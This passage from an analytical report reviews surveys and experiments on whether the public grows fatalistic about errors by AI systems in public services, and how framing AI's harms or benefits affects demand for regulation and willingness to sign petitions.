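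Many people also thought of AI in a way closer to fatalism, as a force separate from humans, and some interviewees said that it thought for itself and could one day take over. After the researchers explained that AI is a computer process for finding patterns in data and has no awareness, participants talked about it more as a tool that people could control. Based on such results, FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tells campaigners that separating AI from human intelligence "reduces fatalism and fear". It also advises them not to present AI's harms as inevitable.

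FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three online experiments with 7,867 people, who read either a short message or nothing and then rated a series of statements. Twelve of the statements measured efficacy, four each about government, corporations and society. One was "It is realistic to believe that our government can reduce bias in AI." These are among the few survey items directly about whether anyone can correct a fault in AI. They also cover government and companies separately, as a measure of fatalism about error should.

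However, the supplement contains no results for these twelve statements. The effects it reports are on how well people understood bias and whether they thought AI needed humans. Two messages about the people who build and run AI lowered agreement that it does not need humans by about 4% and 6%, compared with the group that read nothing. Understanding that people build a system helps someone believe that people can repair it, but does not guarantee that belief. The claim about fatalism seems to rest mainly on the interviews and on six discussion groups with 36 people in total. Participants may have repeated what they had just read, and the researchers did not check later whether the change lasted.

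The fear that subsided was also mostly fear of conscious machines, which has little to do with wrong benefit decisions. The researchers acknowledge that telling people that AI lacks human awareness may lead them to conclude that it also lacks human fallibility. A claimant who believed this would be less fatalistic about machines in general and less likely to check a letter from one. The researchers therefore recommend also explaining how people and biased data shape AI's results.

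Part of that explanation could backfire too. The toolkit suggests telling people that AI "echoes" society's injustices, and that bias is systemic and not a glitch. This may be accurate, but listeners could conclude that nobody can fix the system until society changes. The activists in Los Angeles who thought this way had a group to act with, but a person without one might give up. The institute could help test this by publishing its efficacy results for each message.

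FrameWorks designed its research to help advocates, including what it calls "progressive movements", increase support for regulation. It therefore had little reason to look for cases in which believing that harm is inevitable makes people angrier and more active. This does not make its findings wrong, and it published its questions and samples in detail. Its survey participants had volunteered for paid online panels, and the researchers did not weight their answers to match the population.

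### The people national polls miss

A national poll reaches very few people whom an algorithm has seriously harmed. The recognised victims of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal make up roughly one adult in 370, so a survey of 1,500 Dutch adults would be expected to include about four of them. Robodebt harmed about 2% of Australian adults, but a sample of that size would still contain only about 33 people it affected. A pollster could not tell from so few people whether those wrongly billed were more fatalistic than everyone else.

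Only about one in ten of the people selected for the 2015 telephone survey took part. Someone who has stopped opening official letters may also hang up on a stranger asking about trust in government. If so, people who have withdrawn from institutions will be missing from polls as well as from complaint files, and the results will overstate the public's willingness to act.

Even for people who do answer, the questions don't establish whether they think errors are inevitable. The German survey on credit scoring had no question about whether people thought anyone could reduce errors. The American polls cover control, confidence and regulation, usually without mentioning mistakes. Someone who says that government cannot regulate AI effectively might mean that the technology is too complex, that companies are too powerful or that the current president is not interested. Only the first is close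 to a belief that errors are inevitable.

Better survey questions would ask about a particular error. Interviewers could describe a family that wrongly lost its benefit, then ask whether the ministry could have prevented the mistake, whether an appeal would succeed, and whether the ministry would change the system if thousands of people objected. People who are fatalistic only about the ministry would answer yes to the first question and no to the last. A single question about control could not identify them.

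Researchers could put these questions to the people affected if authorities shared their lists of everyone their systems have flagged, including those who never replied. Australia's Department of Human Services had such a list after its 2015 trial of the Robodebt letters. A short telephone survey of those who did not reply could have shown how many thought the debt was correct, how many thought it was pointless to object, and how many had never received the letter.

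## Experiments on loss of control and political action

In polls, many people doubt they can control AI but still want rules for it. Polls don't vary people's sense of control, so they cannot show whether losing it makes people give up. In an experiment, researchers can vary how much control people think they have, then ask them what they want or give them a petition to sign.

### Losing control over public services

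Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, asked 1,201 British adults from an online panel to imagine how their country handled tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. Each participant read one description of each service, chosen at random from five versions. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

In the human version, officials did the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In the benefits version, AI did much of it faster and more consistently. The remaining versions repeated these benefits and added a paragraph about a problem:

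- Hard to reverse: the service had come to rely on AI so heavily that people had lost the skills to do without it.
- Hard to contest: a person who received a wrong decision had little chance of getting it corrected.
- Hard to assess: the developer kept the AI's criteria secret, and even officials did not know how it decided.

Some details of the welfare versions resemble real cases. In the hard-to-reverse version, the AI makes systematic errors on claims from self-employed people with irregular incomes, and no one left in the office can find the cause. In the hard-to-contest version, overloaded staff approve most decisions without checking them, and the first stage of appeal is another AI review.

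After each description, participants rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with four statements. Two were about trust in government and two about loss of control, such as whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" made decisions affecting their lives. After the human version, the average was 3.21 for trust and 4.14 for loss of control. The table shows how much the other versions changed these averages, with 95% confidence intervals.

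| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| AI with benefits | +0.51 (0.40 to 0.62) | +0.36 (0.24 to 0.48) |
| Hard to reverse | −0.51 (−0.63 to −0.40) | +1.29 (1.17 to 1.41) |
| Hard to contest | −0.45 (−0.56 to −0.34) | +1.22 (1.10 to 1.34) |
| Hard to assess | −0.55 (−0.66 to −0.44) | +1.29 (1.17 to 1.41) |

When AI brought only benefits, people trusted the government more but still felt less in control. The warnings reduced trust by about half a point and had a much larger effect on the feeling of lost control. The effect on lost control appeared for all three services, but for welfare only the hard-to-assess version clearly reduced trust. Trust may have had less room to fall there because it was already lowest after the human version of the welfare service, which described waits of four to six weeks and the hardship they caused.

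Participants also said whether the government should use more AI, less AI or about the same amount. About 45% wanted more after the human version, and 23% did after the benefits version. After the warnings, between 66% and 71% wanted less. People who respond to losing control by giving up would have little reason to ask for less AI, so these results are evidence against the simplest form of resignation.

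The evidence is limited because participants judged the amount of AI in an imagined country. Someone who thinks AI should check forms for missing entries could want more AI where officials do everything by hand and less where a machine decides everything, without changing their mind. A few answers may also have echoed the text, because participants given the hard-to-contest tax version rated the statement about anonymous forces shortly after reading that an "anonymous machine" made the important decisions.

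A resigned person could still ask for less AI, and the main experiment did not measure whether participants expected the government to listen. An earlier test with 301 people from the same panel measured something closer to this. Those who read the hard-to-contest version agreed 0.90 points less that they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state. The same description made people in the main experiment much keener to limit AI, so lower confidence in appeals went together with a stronger demand for limits, although participants could express that demand with one click.

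### Why early success could lead to failure

Wuttke and colleagues based their warnings on principal–agent theory, which studies what happens when a principal delegates a task to an agent whose work the principal cannot fully check. Ministers, for example, rely on civil servants who know more than they do. An AI system has no interests of its own, but biased data or a badly specified goal can make its results differ from what ministers or the public want.

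The researchers argue that governments risk "failure by success". AI speeds up routine work, people like the faster service and trust the government more, and officials give AI more to do. Experienced staff leave, and those who remain understand fewer of the decisions and correct fewer mistakes. Eventually the public realises that nobody can properly check, reverse or challenge the system, and trust falls, but by then it is expensive to go back.

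The experiment supports the beginning and end of this account but not the sequence, because participants read about finished situations instead of living through a change. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not survey future citizens and used the warnings to imitate an awareness they expect to spread. That awareness may not spread if people never learn that a model was involved, as in the Dutch case.

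If the researchers are right, people will object least while an office still has the staff to do without AI, and most after those staff have gone. By then the office might be unable to give protesters what they want, and people could correctly conclude that objecting is useless. In that case, fatalism would result from the failure to act earlier rather than cause it.

### Willingness to sign a petition

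In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinions and also offered them real petitions. In October and November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement about automation and AI, and a control group of 3,304 read none.

The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic one predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy. All three were about the economy, so the experiment does not test how people respond to wrong decisions about benefits or arrests.

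Participants then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements. The table shows the control group's answers and the change in percentage points after each statement. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

| | Politicians should intervene | Would sign any petition | Would sign the pessimistic petition |
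|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | 64% | 45% | 17% |
| Optimistic | −2.6* | −3.0* | −2.3* |
| Balanced | +4.0* | −3.5* | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7* | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The pessimistic statement made more people want politicians to act, but it did not make noticeably more people willing to act themselves. A warning can therefore increase demand for government action while leaving pressure on the government almost unchanged. If gloomy predictions about AI made people fatalistic, the statement should have made them less willing to act, but it did not.

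Battiston and colleagues conclude that bringing AI into politics reduces people's potential to mobilise. This matters less for safety than it seems, because the two statements that reduced willingness to sign did so in different ways. The balanced statement mostly reduced support for the petition to promote AI, which fell by 3.4 points. Only the optimistic statement clearly reduced support for the petition to protect workers. It promised that things would go well, so people probably felt reassured rather than powerless.

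The reduction was also largest in the United States, where the optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness to sign by about 5 points. In Germany and Italy, the statements lowered it by 1 to 3 points, and these reductions were not statistically significant. The differences between countries were not significant either, so they could be due to chance.

The pessimistic statement did affect one group, the 2,664 participants over 65. It raised their willingness to sign by 6.7 points, nearly all of it for the pessimistic petition. Many of them would have been retired, with no job to lose, so they may have been thinking of their children or society in general. However, the researchers compared many subgroups, so some differences would be expected by chance.

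These effects on policy preferences had all disappeared when the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, which may have outweighed the effect of a short text. One speech seems unlikely to make a person permanently more or less active. Years of hearing the same message might, but the experiment did not test that.

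### The gap between saying and signing

Across all groups, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but around 3% did. The design partly explains the gap. Participants chose a petition during the survey but received the link only on the final screen, because the polling company would not allow it earlier. Some may have wanted to finish. Others may have disliked signing in public, although the researchers tried to reduce this worry by adding about 30 fake signatures to each petition beforehand.

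The researchers could not tell which statement each signatory had read, so the main result covers only what people said they would do, and nobody knows whether the statements affected real signing. If the same proportion followed through in every group, a 3-point fall in willingness would lower the signing rate by about 0.2 points, or six people in the optimistic group of 2,773.

The signatures do suggest that worry leads people to act more than enthusiasm does. In the control group, about a quarter of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12% of the actual signatures, compared with 36% for the pessimistic petition and 52% for the balanced one. These shares are approximate because only about 340 people, or 3% of the sample, signed.

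Battiston and colleagues point out that 3% of the American population would amount to 6.8 million signatures. But their participants had just answered questions about AI and then received a link, whereas most people would first have to hear of the petition and care enough to look for it. Support for regulation in opinion polls would probably also fall if people had to act on it. The drop may be smaller among those who have suffered an error, since a parent facing a false debt has far more reason to fill in a form than a survey participant has to sign a petition.

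### Whether warnings about jobs put people off politics

Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, found that pessimism about AI's effect on jobs discourages political engagement. In a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries, those who thought AI replaced more work than it created were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology, even after the researchers allowed for political and social differences. Because something else could explain this link, the researchers also ran preregistered experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States.

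Participants in the experiments read about a future in which AI either replaced human labour or created new jobs. Those who read that AI replaced labour reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future developments in AI. This is the clearest experimental sign that a bleak account of AI can make people less willing to act. But because the experiments compared the two accounts with each other, the difference could mean that the bleak account discouraged people or that the optimistic one encouraged them.

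The petition experiment had the opposite result. People who had read the pessimistic statement were about 4 points more willing to sign than those who had read the optimistic one. One possible reason is that the studies measured different things, and a person may be willing to sign a petition but not to join a debate. Another is that the pessimistic politician promised to protect workers, which in Witte's model would make action more likely. A study could test this by giving everyone the same prediction but only half of them the promise.

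The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* says that the researchers did not examine the psychological mechanism behind this effect. They suggest telling people that the future of AI "is not predetermined" and that democratic choices can shape it, a plausible remedy for fatalism that they did not test. Their participants may also have been reacting to the prospect of losing work rather than to a belief that nobody could prevent it.

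Pessimism about jobs does not stop people from wanting AI regulated. According to *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5% of respondents thought AI had a range of negative economic effects, and these respondents favoured taxing and regulating it. They may still be less inclined to push for stronger rules. A poll about regulation would then overstate the pressure on government, because few of them would exert any.

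Good news about AI seems to weaken support for regulation more directly. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which messages about AI's environmental benefits made people more optimistic and lowered their support for regulation. The optimistic statement in the petition experiment had a similar effect. An authority that wants less scrutiny may therefore gain more by advertising a system's benefits than by persuading people that its errors are unavoidable.

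### Everyday harms and warnings of catastrophe

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about human extinction have failed to produce a mass movement and that warnings about everyday harms would do better. They want strong rules against the gravest risks, and see emphasizing everyday harms as the way to win support for those rules.

The researchers offer three psychological reasons warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. By contrast, a parent can easily imagine a child coming to harm through a chatbot. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots, including that of a teenager, Adam Raine. Search data record behavior, but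 searching takes little effort, and the researchers warn that such data are volatile.

Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Every question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

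This method ranks messages well but does not measure how many people each would lead to act. If the best message led 2 people in 100 to sign something and the worst led 1, the ranking could look the same as if they had led 60 and 30. Participants also had to predict their own behaviour, and the petition experiment shows how unreliable such predictions can be.

The petition experiment also casts doubt on the winning theme. Its pessimistic statement was about jobs and came from a politician promising to help, yet it did not make people significantly more willing to sign. Trippenbach and colleagues found a possible reason in their discussion groups. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. People who see a harm as their own problem to solve may not be fatalistic, but they put no pressure on anyone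 else to solve it.

The claim about catastrophe is better supported, but only for the messages tested. Existential risk scored worst or second worst of the six themes in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. But a theme's score depends on how well its messages are written. One poorly received message pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been around zero, the middle of the scale. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence that the three psychological mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

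A later commercial test, Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), found that people supported six policies on AI whether or not they worried about catastrophe. It also found that people's response to a warning depends on who gives it. The consultancy's first script argued that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, became public, and Engagious changed the script. People may take catastrophic risk more seriously when campaigners can point to something that has already happened.

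None of the six themes in the 2025 test covered wrong decisions by public authorities. Such errors are concrete, as the argument requires, but most people have never been wrongly accused of fraud and may not expect to be. The English exam protests fit the argument well, since every pupil could see how the model had affected them. Robodebt fits less well because, although its harm was just as concrete, most Australians did not receive a notice.

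Trippenbach and colleagues hope that rules won by campaigning against everyday harms, such as independent audits and testing before release, will also guard against catastrophes. They admit that campaigns could stall after winning superficial changes, such as age limits on chatbots. For wrongly flagged claimants, a similarly superficial change might be more polite letters with no change to the model that flagged them.

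### Telling people that errors are inevitable

The central claim about fatalism is that believing algorithmic errors are inevitable weakens the pressure to prevent them. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by describing the same error to everyone, telling some people that it was inevitable and others that it was preventable, and comparing what they did.

The hard-to-reverse version in the British experiment comes closest to testing the belief that errors are unavoidable. Its welfare and tax scenarios described returning to human decisions as nearly impossible, and the great majority of participants still wanted less AI. But staff who cannot replace a model might still be able to improve it, so an irreversible system does not necessarily make errors unavoidable. The versions in which the AI was hard to contest or assess also produced very similar results, so there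 is no sign that irreversibility had a distinct effect.

Another experiment varied when people were told AI would arrive, but not whether they could influence it. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes how Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of "transformative AI" that ranged from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views about government safety nets. People who hear that a large change is imminent do not necessarily want more government protection, though this may be because they are confident about their own jobs.

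Incidents can have a stronger effect than forecasts. In an experiment in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, participants who read news coverage of the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data became more supportive of regulating technology and gave the issue more importance. Anger helped to explain the change. That scandal involved people misusing data. If algorithmic mistakes provoke less anger, as some experiments on discrimination suggest, news of them may produce less demand for rules.

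A direct test would be fairly simple to design. All participants would read about a family that lost its benefit because a model wrongly flagged the claim. Half would also read that no system can avoid such mistakes, and the other half that officials had dropped a check that would have caught this one. Within each group, half would learn that appeals usually succeed and half that they usually fail. Comparing the four groups would show whether people are more deterred from acting by the belief that errors are unavoidable or by the belief that appeals fail.

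Researchers would then need to record an action and link it to what each person had read. If 3% of people normally signed a petition, about 1,500 people in each group would give a good chance of detecting a message that halved the rate. Detecting a fall from 3% to 2.5% would take about 17,000 in each group. An experiment the size of any described here could therefore miss a small effect, even though that effect could mean thousands fewer complaints in a country with hundreds of thousands of wrongly flagged claimants.
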